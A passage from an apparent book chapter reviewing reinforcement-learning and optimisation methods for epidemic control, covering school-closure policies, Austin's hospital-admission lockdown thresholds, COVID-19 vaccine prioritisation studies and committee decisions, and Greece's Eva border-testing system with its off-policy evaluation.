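Iannucci and colleagues also acknowledge that their policies were trained on the same reward later used to score them, while the government was pursuing other aims. Authorities may, for instance, want to move gradually between levels, which the researchers' method does not require.

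### Did the learner find the best policy?

A learned policy can fail because the simulator is wrong or because training missed a better policy within it. Researchers can test for the second problem fairly directly. *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (Libin, Moonens and colleagues, 2020) does so for school closures during an influenza pandemic.

Their simulator divides Great Britain into 379 districts. Each district has its own SEIR model with four age groups, and commuters carry the infection between districts. Every week the policy opens or closes a district's schools, with a total budget of two, four or six weeks of closure. The reward counts only infections, so it doesn't require weighing missed school against infections, but someone still has to set the budget.

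To check the learner, Libin and colleagues took one district at a time and removed the randomness from its epidemic. A policy is then just a list of open and closed weeks. The epidemic lasts at most 25 weeks, so with up to six closures there are about 245,000 possible lists, and a computer can try them all. They found the best list for ten districts with different age structures, at two values of R (1.8 and 2.4) and with all three budgets, which gave them 60 answers to compare with the learned policies.

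Libin and colleagues then trained policies on the random version of the model and ran each on 1,000 simulated epidemics. The learned policies matched the exhaustive search in every setting. This test provides a rather good guarantee about the learner, but the best fixed schedule for an average epidemic may not be the best response to one that runs early or late. They therefore call the exhaustive result a proxy for the true optimum.

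Bolshov and Chumachenko estimated that even near-perfect timing of school closures reduced infections by only about 10% compared with leaving schools open. A better learner could not have improved on this by much, because the available action and its budget limited the effect.

Exhaustive search does not work for larger problems. Libin and colleagues also trained a single policy for 11 closely connected districts in Cornwall and Devon, which allow 2,048 combinations of open and closed districts each week. This joint policy prevented more infections than 11 separately trained policies did, particularly when R was 1.8. The joint policy's score at that value was still rising when training ended, so a better one may well exist. They also found the joint policy hard to interpret.

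Checking the learner on a simplified problem should still be mandatory, because it takes little computing time and catches training failures that better data would not reveal. Iannucci and colleagues could also run this check, since ten decisions among four levels give only about a million possible schedules over their 100-day horizon.

But the check does not make the policy usable, because Libin and colleagues' policies need the exact number of susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people in each age group, and no health department has these figures.

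### Deciding from test results

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that uses only information a government could collect. Its agent-based simulator models a town of 1,000 people who move hour by hour between homes, offices, shops, a school and a hospital. The policy receives only summaries of test results and hospital cases, along with the current stage of restrictions. Each day it can tighten or relax restrictions by one stage, or leave them unchanged, on a five-stage scale.

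Each day, testing in this town reaches 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill. Reported infections therefore undercount actual infections and lag behind them.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses the stage, and a critic, which estimates how well things will go from there. During training, the critic receives the true infection counts from the simulator, while the actor receives only the test data. The critic is dropped after training, so the finished policy doesn't need the true counts.

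Over 30 simulated epidemics of 120 days each, the learned policy beat the best hand-made rule on every reported measure, including deaths and peak hospital demand. It used looser restrictions while keeping critical cases within the hospital's ten beds. It also worked well when applied to a town of 10,000.

When Kompella and colleagues let their learned policy act daily, it switched back and forth between the two strictest stages around day 40, which would be hard for a government to impose on a real town. Encouragingly, the policy still performed well when it could act only every three days, and weekly decisions lowered the reward slightly.

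The baseline was weak, though. The best hand-made rule imposes the strictest stage once ten people are infected, holds it for 30 days, and then steps down one stage every ten days regardless of how infections change. Because it can't tighten restrictions again, it is easy to beat when infections rebound. None of the five benchmarks was a tuned threshold rule, so the experiment does not show whether the neural network was necessary.

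The simulator is also only loosely tied to real data. The team guessed the contact rates and adjusted only the average infectiousness of a person until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden. They searched values from 0.01 to 0.03 and settled on 0.03, the top of the range, so a higher value might have fitted better. They assumed that tests miss only 1% of infections. Ten beds per 1,000 people is also generous, because hospitals in Austin, Texas, estimated that they had about 0.7 beds per 1,000 for COVID patients, including those in ordinary wards.

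Kompella and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They say that any real use would require working with local experts to fit the simulator to the community, and that decision-makers must know its assumptions. Two of the team, Spencer Fox and Lauren Ancel Meyers of the University of Texas at Austin, also worked on a much simpler system that a city adopted.

### The thresholds that Austin used

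In spring 2020 Austin's mayor and the county judge, who heads the county government, asked university researchers when the city should return to lockdown. In response, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) proposed a threshold rule. Lockdown begins when the seven-day average of new COVID hospital admissions exceeds a trigger. It ends when admissions are back below the trigger and COVID patients fill less than 60% of the beds available for them.

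Report 9 had proposed switching restrictions on and off in this way, but with thresholds that people chose. Duque and colleagues used a computer to search for the triggers that would minimise days of lockdown while protecting hospitals. The best triggers were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that. With these, they expected 135 days of lockdown in total by September 2021, and hospital demand did not exceed capacity in any of their 300 simulated epidemics. A hand-picked trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

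The guarantee covered little beyond hospital beds. Duque and colleagues expected about 2,900 deaths under their rule, compared with 81 under a continuous lockdown. Permanently relaxing restrictions on 1 May would have led to almost the same number of deaths as their rule, not counting those caused by full hospitals. These figures assume that the city could cut transmission to high-risk residents by 95%. With an 80% cut, even newly optimised triggers led to about 350 days of lockdown and 6,500 deaths.

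Austin introduced a four-stage version in May 2020. Yang and colleagues describe its design and the city's experience with it. The stages run from blue, with masks and distancing recommended, through yellow and orange to red, a stay-at-home order. Yang and colleagues chose new hospital admissions as the indicator because case counts depend on how much testing is done, and deaths come weeks too late. The city stays in each stage for at least two weeks, which prevents the kind of rapid switching that Kompella and colleagues saw.

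In an analysis starting in October 2020, the search set the triggers for yellow, orange and red at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. Yang and colleagues compared these triggers with four alternatives in the same simulator, assuming 331 available intensive-care beds.

| Rule | Trigger for red | Median days in red | Simulated epidemics that exceed intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | Over 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
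| Optimised, yellow and red only | Over 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised to protect total hospital beds | Over 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| French national rule | COVID patients in over 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard reopening criteria | Over 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

Adding blue and orange to the yellow-and-red rule cut the median time in red by 51 days, though partly by replacing it with time in orange. The third rule came from the same search but protected the wrong quantity, because intensive care fills up before the ordinary wards do. The French and Harvard rules did worse overall, but they weren't designed for Austin, and the optimised rules had an advantage because they were tuned in the simulator used to test them.

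The 2.7% failure rate comes close to a proper statistical guarantee. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds using 300 simulated epidemics and tested them on 300 new ones, of which eight exceeded capacity. This gives 95% confidence that the rule fails in fewer than 5% of epidemics, but only for epidemics generated by their simulator and a capacity of 331 beds.

Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available beds to 200 almost immediately, in October 2020, because of staffing problems and a rise in other patients. The median simulated epidemic under the original thresholds peaked at 255 intensive-care patients, so the chance of running out of beds rose from 2.7% to more than 50%, even though neither the virus nor the thresholds had changed. Any recommendation that depends on hospital capacity should therefore state the capacity it assumes and when the hospitals last confirmed it.

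The researchers caught the problem because they checked their assumptions every week. They reran the search and found that the triggers for orange and red should be lower. The city feared that announcing this immediately would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions started to rise. Officials still left time to prepare residents for the change, but for a while the published triggers were not the ones they intended to follow.

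Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020 and stayed there for 48 days. Intensive-care occupancy peaked on 12 January, just below the 200 beds available. A late trigger would have been very hard to make up for, partly because red is weaker than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues estimate that it leaves R at 1.02 in a fully susceptible population, so under red the epidemic shrinks only because some residents are already immune.

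By late March 2021, the county that contains most of Austin had recorded 73 COVID deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole and 120 for the county around Houston. Yang and colleagues, who include Austin's mayor, credit the alert system with part of this difference. They may be right, but Texas counties differ in age, income and willingness to follow advice, and state orders also limited how full restaurants, bars and shops could be. Austin's experience is good evidence that a city can run a learned policy for a year and correct it along the way, but we can't tell from it how the city would have fared with thresholds officials had picked by hand.

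## Choosing who is vaccinated first

Austin's thresholds applied to everyone in the city at once, but vaccination planners have to choose who goes first because doses of a new vaccine arrive slowly. In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) assumed, based on the first weeks of the COVID-19 rollout, that a country could vaccinate 0.2% of its population a day. At that rate, giving everyone one dose would take 500 days, and the order affects how many people die.

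### The allocation problem

Arghal, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Protect or prevent?*, divide the population into three groups: people at high risk of dying, people with many contacts (such as shopkeepers and bus drivers), and everybody else. Write S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the susceptible people in each group, as fractions of the whole population, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the share of them who get a dose on a given day. V is the largest fraction of the population that the health service can vaccinate in a day. The problem is then to

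minimise D₁ + D₂ + D₃

while keeping u₁S₁ + u₂S₂ + u₃S₃ ≤ V on every day,

where each D is the number of deaths in a group by a chosen end date. The groups affect each other because they infect each other and compete for the same doses. A government could also minimise infections, or years of life lost, which count a death at 40 more heavily than a death at 85.

Arghal and colleagues prove that at least one of the plans that save the most lives gives each day's whole vaccine supply to one group, until that group has fewer susceptible people left than there are doses. The proof doesn't limit how often the favoured group changes, but in their computations it never changed more than three times.

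### Why the best order can reverse

Take a town of 10,000 workers and 10,000 retired people, with 5,000 doses to give out before an outbreak. Workers infect each other and the retired. Retired people infect nobody, but 5% of those who catch the disease die. (Deaths among workers are rare enough to ignore here.) R is the number of other workers one infected worker infects at the start, and the vaccine prevents infection completely. The share y of unvaccinated people who eventually catch the disease is the same in both groups and satisfies

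y = 1 − e^(−ry)

where r is R times the share of workers who remain unvaccinated.

The order that leads to fewer deaths depends on R. When R is 1.5, vaccinating the retired first leaves r at 1.5 and y at 58%, so 58% of the 5,000 unvaccinated retired people catch the disease and 146 die. Vaccinating workers first lowers r to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. When R is 3, vaccinating workers first lowers r only to 1.5, so 58% of all 10,000 retired people catch the disease and 291 die. Vaccinating the retired first leaves r at 3 and y at 94%, but only 5,000 retired people are still at risk, and 235 die.

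| R | Doses | What the vaccine prevents | Deaths, retired first | Deaths, workers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5,000 | Infection | 146 | Almost none |
| 3 | 5,000 | Infection | 235 | 291 |
| 3 | 7,000 | Infection | 141 | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 5,000 | Death only | 146 | 291 |

A larger supply reverses the order again, because 7,000 doses are enough to stop the outbreak among workers. In the last row, the vaccine prevents death but not infection, so vaccinating a worker protects no one else. The best order also depends on whether the goal is to reduce deaths or infections. With R at 3 and 5,000 doses, vaccinating workers first leads to 56 more deaths but about 5,400 fewer infections.

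In the simulations of Arghal and colleagues, vaccinating high-contact people first works best at intermediate rates of contact. When the disease spreads very slowly, there is little transmission to prevent, and when it spreads very fast, it reaches vulnerable people before the high-contact group has been vaccinated. The size of that group matters for the same reason. If a vaccine protects only its recipient, putting high-contact people first is never best, as in the last row of the table.

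Supply also has a more complicated effect than in the town. *Models of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation* (Saadi, Chi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 modelling studies, eight of which found that the best order for preventing deaths depended on the share of people vaccinated. With very few doses, vaccination hardly slows the epidemic, so people at high risk should go first. With more doses, vaccinating the young or well connected first can prevent more deaths. With a very large supply, there are enough doses both to slow the epidemic and to protect people at high risk, and older people should go first again.

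### Does oldest-first hold up?

Bubar and colleagues compared five vaccination orders in an SEIR model with age groups. They assumed that the vaccine blocks 90% of infections and that no more than 70% of any age group accepts it. Vaccinating the over-60s first minimised deaths when R was 1.3 or higher without vaccination. At 1.2 or lower, starting with people aged 20 to 49 was better, though usually by a small margin. Starting with that younger group minimised infections at every R they tried. When they assumed that the vaccine worked less well in old age and set R at 1.5, vaccinating the over-60s first still usually minimised deaths if protection began to decline only from age 70 and was at least 25% in the over-80s.

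Laura Matrajt and colleagues found that who should be vaccinated first depends on how effective the vaccine is. According to the University of Washington's summary of their work, a weakly effective vaccine should go first to older and high-risk people, but a more effective one prevents the most deaths if it goes to the age groups that transmit most. Their later study, *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), found that protecting older adults directly was always best when vaccination took place during moderate or fast spread. In one scenario, with R at 1.5 and enough vaccine for 30% of people, the best allocation averted 59% of deaths, compared with 12% when doses were shared in proportion to group size.

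*Modelling optimal vaccination strategy for SARS-CoV-2 in the UK* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2021) also found that vaccinating the oldest first was best across a range of assumptions about the vaccine. Most of the studies that Saadi and colleagues reviewed agree when the aim is to prevent deaths, but ten found that people at higher risk of infection should be vaccinated before those at higher risk of dying. One of the ten assumed that vaccinating the vulnerable takes as long as vaccinating everyone else, a much larger group, which makes its result hard to take seriously.

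Arghal and colleagues, the strongest dissenters, computed the best plan for about 911,000 combinations of parameters. In 42% of them, vaccinating high-contact people first led to substantially fewer deaths than vaccinating high-risk people first. In a simulated nursing home, for instance, it was better to vaccinate the medical staff before the residents.

The studies disagree partly because they define the groups differently. People aged 20 to 49 are a large group whose habits vary widely. The high-contact group in *Protect or prevent?* is defined mainly by occupation and makes up about 16% of the US population, so vaccinating it takes about a month at the assumed US rate of 0.5% of the population a day. A small group that accounts for much of the transmission is a better target, if officials can find its members. Saadi and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed included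 the cost or feasibility of finding them.

The 42% is a share of the combinations on a grid, many of which may never occur, so it is not the chance that a real country should have chosen differently. By default, the simulated outbreaks also begin among people who are neither high-risk nor high-contact, which leaves time to block transmission to high-risk people. In most countries, the virus had already reached older people by the time vaccines arrived. For COVID-19 in late 2020, vaccinating the oldest first therefore still looks like the better choice for a whole country, though not for every institution within it.

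### What the committees did with the models

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises the UK government on vaccines. In September 2020, JCVI reported that modelling supported a high priority for older adults as long as the vaccine was safe and effective for them. It also reasoned that simple age-based programmes are easier to deliver and usually achieve higher uptake. Its priority order followed estimates of how many people in each group would need a vaccine to prevent one death.

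The JCVI put preventing deaths before reducing transmission because supplies might be short and data on whether the vaccine prevented transmission would be lacking, according to a paper for the committee published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The town example shows why this was reasonable. With R at 1.5, vaccinating the retired first leads to 146 deaths whether or not the vaccine blocks infection, while vaccinating workers first leads to almost none if it does and 291 if it doesn't. Nobody had yet measured whether it did. JCVI's *advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) accordingly made preventing deaths and protecting health and social care its first priorities.

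Uptake may matter as much as the order of vaccination. SPI-M-O calculated that if 20% of the over-75s without direct protection caught the disease, 40,700 would die with 75% of the age group vaccinated, and 23,800 with 90% vaccinated. A clever order that confuses people, and so lowers uptake, could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

In early 2021, JCVI reconsidered the order for the second phase. It compared direct protection, vaccinating to reduce transmission, and giving priority to exposed occupations, and kept the age-based order. *JCVI issues interim advice on Phase 2 of COVID-19 vaccination programme rollout* reports that, in the models, deploying vaccines quickly did the most to prevent severe outcomes.

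American officials gave occupation more weight. After health workers and care-home residents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put frontline essential workers in the same phase as the over-75s. *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* (2021) reports that the agency based its decision on scientific evidence, feasibility and ethics, and that no earlier model had included all the characteristics it used to rank people. According to Saadi and colleagues, the World Health Organization's immunisation advisers had few modelling results at the end of 2020, mostly for rich countries with high transmission. In each case, modelling was one input to a decision that also depended on ethics and logistics.

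### Learned vaccination policies

Some policies described as optimising vaccination do not choose who is vaccinated first. In *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained policies that set mask-wearing, vaccination and, in some versions, school and workplace closures each week for a year. The policies use the number of simulated people in each compartment to decide how many of the available doses to give. One of the two learning algorithms beat every baseline in all six test settings, but the baselines were an aggressive plan, a lax plan and random choices. The study also assumed that the simulator's transition rates were known. During a shortage, a government already intends to use every dose, so the harder problem is deciding who gets them.

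Three systems from 2023 and 2024 do address that problem. Liu and colleagues describe one by Dong and colleagues that uses Q-learning to pick people from a social network one at a time until it has chosen a set share, such as 20%. Ling and colleagues' system, mentioned earlier, divides a daily supply between regions. *Cooperating Graph Neural Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vaccine Prioritization* (2023) combines reinforcement learning with a graph neural network, which scores each point in a network using information about its neighbours.

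A more recent study shows that some reported gains can mean little. In *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization*, Ohemeng and Afful (2026) used a network of 1,005 email users to represent contacts between people, and simulated vaccinating 50 of the users before an outbreak. Their graph neural network chose whom to vaccinate based on each person's place in the network, including the number of contacts and how often the person lay on the shortest path between two others. They compared it with simple rules, such as vaccinating the people with the most contacts, in 30 simulated outbreaks each. Infections peaked at 381 on average with the graph neural network and at 480 to 498 with the simple rules.

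Ohemeng and Afful conclude that learning-based vaccination can significantly outperform simple rules. But they report the first figure as 381 ± 269 and call the range a 95% confidence interval. For an average of 30 runs, that would imply more variation than a network of this size allows, so the ranges are probably standard deviations. The gap to the best simple rule is 99 people, and the margin of error would then be about 125, so chance could explain it. Each outbreak starts with one randomly chosen person and may die out at once. A few more outbreaks ending this way would produce a gap like this. They would also explain why outbreaks under the graph network peaked earliest, which the researchers interpret as faster suppression.

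The same paper has a theorem ranking the simple rules, with the shortest-path rule best and a rule based on layers of the network worst. The argument relies on approximations, and in the simulations the layer-based rule had the lowest peak of the three and the shortest-path rule the highest, so a claimed proof should be checked like any other guarantee. The comparison also included a reinforcement-learning policy that the researchers had not trained, so its poor result is not evidence against reinforcement learning. The email users have no ages, so the experiment cannot compare deaths or test the oldest-first order that governments used.

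All these results come from simulation. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that, in epidemic control, learning works better inside simulation and optimisation than as a stand-alone source of policies.

Ordinary priority lists may not need reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues computed the best plan in 11 seconds on average on an ordinary computer. In 93.4% of their cases, the best plan was one of two simple orders, which put either high-risk or high-contact people first and everybody else last. In the rest, the better of these two orders led to only 2.2% more deaths than the best plan. Even JCVI's nine first-phase groups have only 362,880 possible orders, few enough to test every one in a fast compartmental model. As with lockdown thresholds, a learned policy should have to beat the best of these simple orders before anyone considers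 using it.

### What to require before the first dose

Mistakes in vaccination order are harder to correct than a mistaken lockdown because a government cannot take back doses it has given. If 0.2% of the population is vaccinated each day, doses for 12% of the population will have been used by the time an error is discovered after 60 days. Austin could correct its thresholds as it went along, but a vaccination programme can only redirect its remaining doses. The main checks therefore have to come before the programme starts, with fixed dates for reviewing the rest of the vaccination order.

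One of those checks should be to simulate the recommended order twice, once assuming the vaccine reduces transmission as hoped and once assuming it has no effect on transmission. If the order is best only in the first case, the government should vaccinate high-risk people first until data show that the vaccine blocks transmission. If the vaccine does block transmission, this caution could lead to 146 avoidable deaths in the town with R at 1.5. But vaccinating others first on the untested assumption that it does would lead to just as many if the assumption is wrong, and would take doses from the people most likely to die.

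Vaccine supply is also uncertain. *An iterative algorithm for optimizing COVID-19 vaccination strategies considering unknown supply* (2022) presents an algorithm to search for a priority order that performs well when the number of doses is unknown. It works with any epidemic simulator that accepts such an order. A learned policy should also be tested under uncertain supply, both when deliveries arrive on time and when they stop early.

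The order must also make sense to the people who wait. Anyone can check a reason such as "You are 62, and we are now vaccinating people over 70", but someone told "Your position in the contact network gives you a score of 0.41" would have no practical way to challenge a wrong score. A learned policy's output should therefore become a short public list of groups, with criteria that people can verify about themselves, a reason for each group's place and a way to correct mistakes. Researchers who want to use individual scores instead should have to show how many more lives this would save than the best public list, after allowing for lower uptake. Waiting may also have lasting effects. *The Impact of Priority Settings at the Start of COVID-19 Mass Vaccination* (2023) found lower uptake in Japan among people outside the priority groups, although this group included younger, healthier adults who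 might have been less keen anyway.

Finally, the advice should state the assumptions under which the recommended order stops being best. Of the 43 studies that Saadi and colleagues reviewed, 40 varied their assumptions, and in 17 of those the recommended order could change. Even the choice of contact survey can matter. *Vaccination strategies for different contact patterns* (2024) finds that, on economic grounds, middle-aged people should go first under one survey and the youngest under another, although vaccinating the oldest first still leads to fewer deaths.

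Small errors often do little harm, because the two orders perform about equally well near the point where the better one changes. When Arghal and colleagues added random errors to their disease parameters, with a standard deviation of 15%, they still picked the better of the two simple orders 86% of the time. Across all the error levels they tried, deaths rose by less than 2% on average, but by 85% in the worst case. The advice should therefore give the worst loss within the plausible range, not only the average. It should also give the value at which the better order changes, such as an R between 1.2 and 1.3 in Bubar and colleagues' US scenario. If new estimates cross that value, the committee should reconsider who gets the remaining doses.

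## Deciding whom to test at the Greek border

A policy for testing travellers at a border can learn from real results instead of a simulator, because one wrong choice does little harm and the result comes back within two days. Greece used such a system, nicknamed Eva, at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020.

Greece had reopened to tourists on 1 July and could not test everyone. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, who designed Eva, explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that new laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to arrive. Border staff at first tested travellers at random, which gave Eva its initial data, according to WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022).

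### One day of testing

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person completing the form, and its port and date of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that households submitted about 42,000 forms each day during the peak season (6 August to 1 October). Greece could test about 17% of arriving households.

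Eva sorted travellers into types, starting with one type per country, because the forms allowed more than 500,000 combinations of region, age and gender, far too many to estimate separately from about 5,300 tests a day. Once a week, the team ran a LASSO regression on the last 14 days of results. This statistical method keeps only the few characteristics that clearly help to predict a result. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues give the example of Madrid in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. If travellers from Madrid tested positive notably more often than the average for Spain, "Spain" became two types, Madrid and the rest of Spain. Only a handful of regions split off. Age and gender never clearly helped to predict results, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

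Eva then estimated each type's prevalence, the share of its travellers who were infected. The obvious estimate is the number of positives divided by the number of tests. But only about 2 in 1,000 tests were positive, and some countries sent few travellers, so this estimate was less accurate on average than guessing zero for every country. Eva used empirical Bayes instead, which pulls each estimate towards the average of similar types:

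estimate = (s × average + positives) / (s + tests)

Here s is how strongly each country's estimate is pulled toward the average, and the test data determine both s and the average. Suppose the average is 0.2% and s is 200. One positive in 50 tests then gives an estimate of 0.56% instead of 2%, while 100 positives in 5,000 tests give 1.93%. A small country's estimate stays near the average until it has enough test results to move it.

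The team avoided more complex machine learning methods because their estimates were erratic. When the team added one invented positive test from one country to two weeks of data, gradient boosting, one of these methods, cut an unrelated country's estimate by 81% and raised another's to about six times its previous value. Bastani and colleagues prove that an extra positive never lowers any estimate under their method as the number of types grows without limit. This is one of the few proved guarantees about a system that a government has used, although the real system had a limited number of types.

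Just after midnight, Eva allocated the day's tests one by one. Each test went to the traveller type with the highest index, a score that combines estimated prevalence with uncertainty. If travellers of that type were arriving at several ports, Eva used the port with the most tests left, which saved tests at small ports for rarer travellers. It never exceeded a port's budget. Within each type and port, it picked travellers at random. All travellers received a QR code showing border staff whether to test them.

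After being tested, travellers isolated for the 24 to 48 hours that the laboratories needed to produce results. Those who tested positive went into quarantine, and the results were used in the next day's estimates.

Because of this delay, Eva could have kept sending tests to the same uncertain type while waiting for the first results. To prevent this, it updated its estimate for the type after allocating each test, as if the expected result had already arrived. At an estimated prevalence of 0.2%, one test counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative, which left the estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty. Using data from 1 September, the team calculated that without this step Eva would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with a prevalence of about 0.05%, but only about 30% of those from a country with 0.29%. With the step, it tested nearly everyone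 from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

### Why test travellers who look safe?

If Eva had always tested the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others. An outbreak in a country that had looked safe could have gone unnoticed for weeks. Eva therefore used some tests for exploration, which means testing to improve the estimates rather than to catch as many infections as possible that day.

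The general problem is called a contextual bandit. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes it as one in which an agent sees some information about a case, takes an action and observes a reward. Here the information is the traveller's type, the action is to test or not, and the reward is an infection found. Testing a traveller from Madrid today has almost no effect on who is infected on tomorrow's flight, but it does change the information Eva has about that flight.

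Eva's index, called an optimistic Gittins index, puts a value on this knowledge. Imagine choosing between a type with uncertain prevalence and an alternative in which a known share m of tests come back positive. The index is the value of m that makes the two options equally attractive, on the optimistic assumption that one round of testing reveals the type's true prevalence:

m = (1 − d) × estimated prevalence + d × expected value of the larger of m and the true prevalence

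Suppose country A is known to have a prevalence of 0.4%. Country B probably has 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that an outbreak has raised it to 2%. B's average is 0.29%, so a rule based only on the estimate would test travellers from A. With a discount factor d of 0.9, A's index is 0.4% and B's is 1.1%, so Eva would test travellers from B first. If the results came back negative, B's index would fall and Eva would switch to travellers from A.

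From late August, about 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a rule based only on estimated prevalence would not have tested. Most of these travellers were at medium risk, so the tests still found infections. The average estimated prevalence among all tested travellers was about 20% lower than under such a rule, which gives a rough idea of how many fewer infections Eva found each day because it explored. Some officials initially considered these tests wasteful. The designers persuaded them with charts showing a traveller type whose estimated prevalence was moderate but had such a wide interval around it that the type could easily have been one of the riskiest.

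The team also set a minimum of about 500 tests every two weeks for each type with enough arrivals. They say this is roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability, which seems optimistic. At 0.5%, 500 tests find 2.5 infections on average, but there is a 29% chance of finding fewer than two. At 0.1%, there is a 9% chance of finding two or more. A larger minimum would have been hard to fit within the budget, because even 500 tests for each of the roughly 170 countries would have exceeded it.

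Exploration also gives some protection against unfair targeting. When WBUR asked who would prevent such systems from reinforcing discrimination at borders, Hamsa Bastani replied that decisions based on actual outcomes could reduce human bias. This is reasonable as long as the system keeps testing every group. Eva estimated the share of tests that were positive, so testing a country more often did not in itself raise its estimated risk. But if Eva had stopped testing a country, it could not have corrected a mistaken estimate.

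### Estimating what another rule would have found

At the end of the season, Greece knew how many infections Eva had found, but not how many a simpler rule would have found with the same number of tests. Estimating this from existing data is called off-policy evaluation. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes two common approaches. The first is to train a model to predict the missing results, but the model's errors carry over into the estimate. The second, inverse propensity weighting, uses only observed results and gives more weight to those from tests that the other rule would have been more likely to choose than Eva was.

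Take one traveller. Let q be the probability that Eva tests this person and p the probability that the other rule would. Let Y be 1 if the person is infected and 0 if not. If Eva tests the person, count Y × p/q, and otherwise count zero. On average, this gives

q × (Y × p/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = pY

which is the number of infections the other rule would find, on average, by testing this person. Adding up the counts for all travellers gives an estimate for the whole season, even though nobody knows Y for the people Eva did not test.

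For example, suppose 1,000 travellers arrive and there are 200 tests. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that infections are much more common than they were in Greece.

| Type | Travellers | Infected | Eva tests | Eva finds, on average | Random testing tests | Weight p/q | Estimate for random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 10 | 80% | 8 | 20% | 0.25 | 2 |
| Low risk | 800 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 20% | 4 | 4 |

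Eva finds nine infections, and the estimate for random testing is six. This is correct, because testing 20% of the travellers at random finds 20% of the 30 infections on average. But the estimate is noisy. Eva has a 36% chance of finding none of the 20 infections in the low-risk group, and the estimate then falls to about two. If Eva finds two of them, the estimate rises to about ten. The errors average out only over many travellers.

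Exploration is essential here too. If Eva had never tested low-risk travellers, q would be zero for them, and no weighting could recover the four infections that random testing would have found among them. The method also assumes that testing one traveller does not change whether the next is infected. This is close to true at a border but not for lockdowns, where each decision changes the state of the epidemic before the next one is made.

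Bastani and colleagues did not know q exactly, because many people who filled in a form never travelled. They estimated the number of arrivals from the share of selected travellers who turned up. They also excluded the 0.6% of arrivals whom border agents had tested at their own discretion. To limit noise, they dropped the most extreme 2.5% of the weights, along with the infections found using Eva in those cases.

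### How much better was Eva?

The team compared Eva with random testing and with three rules based on public data. Under those three rules, a traveller's chance of being tested was proportional to the origin country's cases per person, deaths per person or share of tests that were positive. All the rules had the same test budget at each port. The ± figures below are standard errors, and the last column gives the approximate 95% range based on them.

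| Rule | Season | Infections found, as a share of Eva's | Eva's advantage | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Peak | 54.1% ± 8.7% | 1.85 times | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Public cases | Peak | 69.0% ± 9.4% | 1.45 times | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Public deaths | Peak | 72.7% ± 10.6% | 1.37 times | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Public positivity | Peak | 79.7% ± 9.3% | 1.25 times | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Random | October | 73.4% ± 11.0% | 1.36 times | 1.1 to 1.9 |
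| Public cases | October | 91.5% ± 11.7% | 1.09 times | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Public deaths | October | 88.8% ± 10.5% | 1.13 times | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Public positivity | October | 87.1% ± 10.4% | 1.14 times | 0.9 to 1.5 |

Eva clearly did better than random testing in the peak season, when random testing would have needed 85% more tests to find as many infections. Its often-quoted advantage of 1.25 to 1.45 times over targeting based on public data is the range across three targeting rules, not a margin of error. The margin of error for each rule is wider than that range, and in October Eva may have had no advantage over any of the three. Targeting matters less when tests are plentiful, and the share of arrivals tested rose from about 18% in the peak season to 31% in October.

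*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that the usual confidence intervals can fail when an algorithm uses earlier results to choose what to test next. Guo and Xu's weighted method gives valid intervals if the selection probabilities settle down in a suitable way, but Eva's kept changing with the epidemic. Bastani and colleagues therefore calculated a cautious upper limit on the error. They assumed that results eight or more days apart were uncorrelated, which matched their data. They also allowed for the worst possible correlation between closer days, so their error ranges are, if anything, probably too wide.

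The comparison favoured the simpler rules in some ways, because they used public data that others had later cleaned up, whereas officials in summer 2020 would have had to work with missing figures and even negative death counts. But none of these rules used Eva's own test results. A natural competitor would use them, reserving a few tests for every country and giving the rest to the countries with the highest recent positivity at the Greek border. The comparison is therefore good evidence for testing travellers directly, but weaker evidence for this algorithm. One-step weighting could not fully settle afterwards whether Eva would have outperformed such a competitor, because the competitor would have collected different results and made different choices later on.

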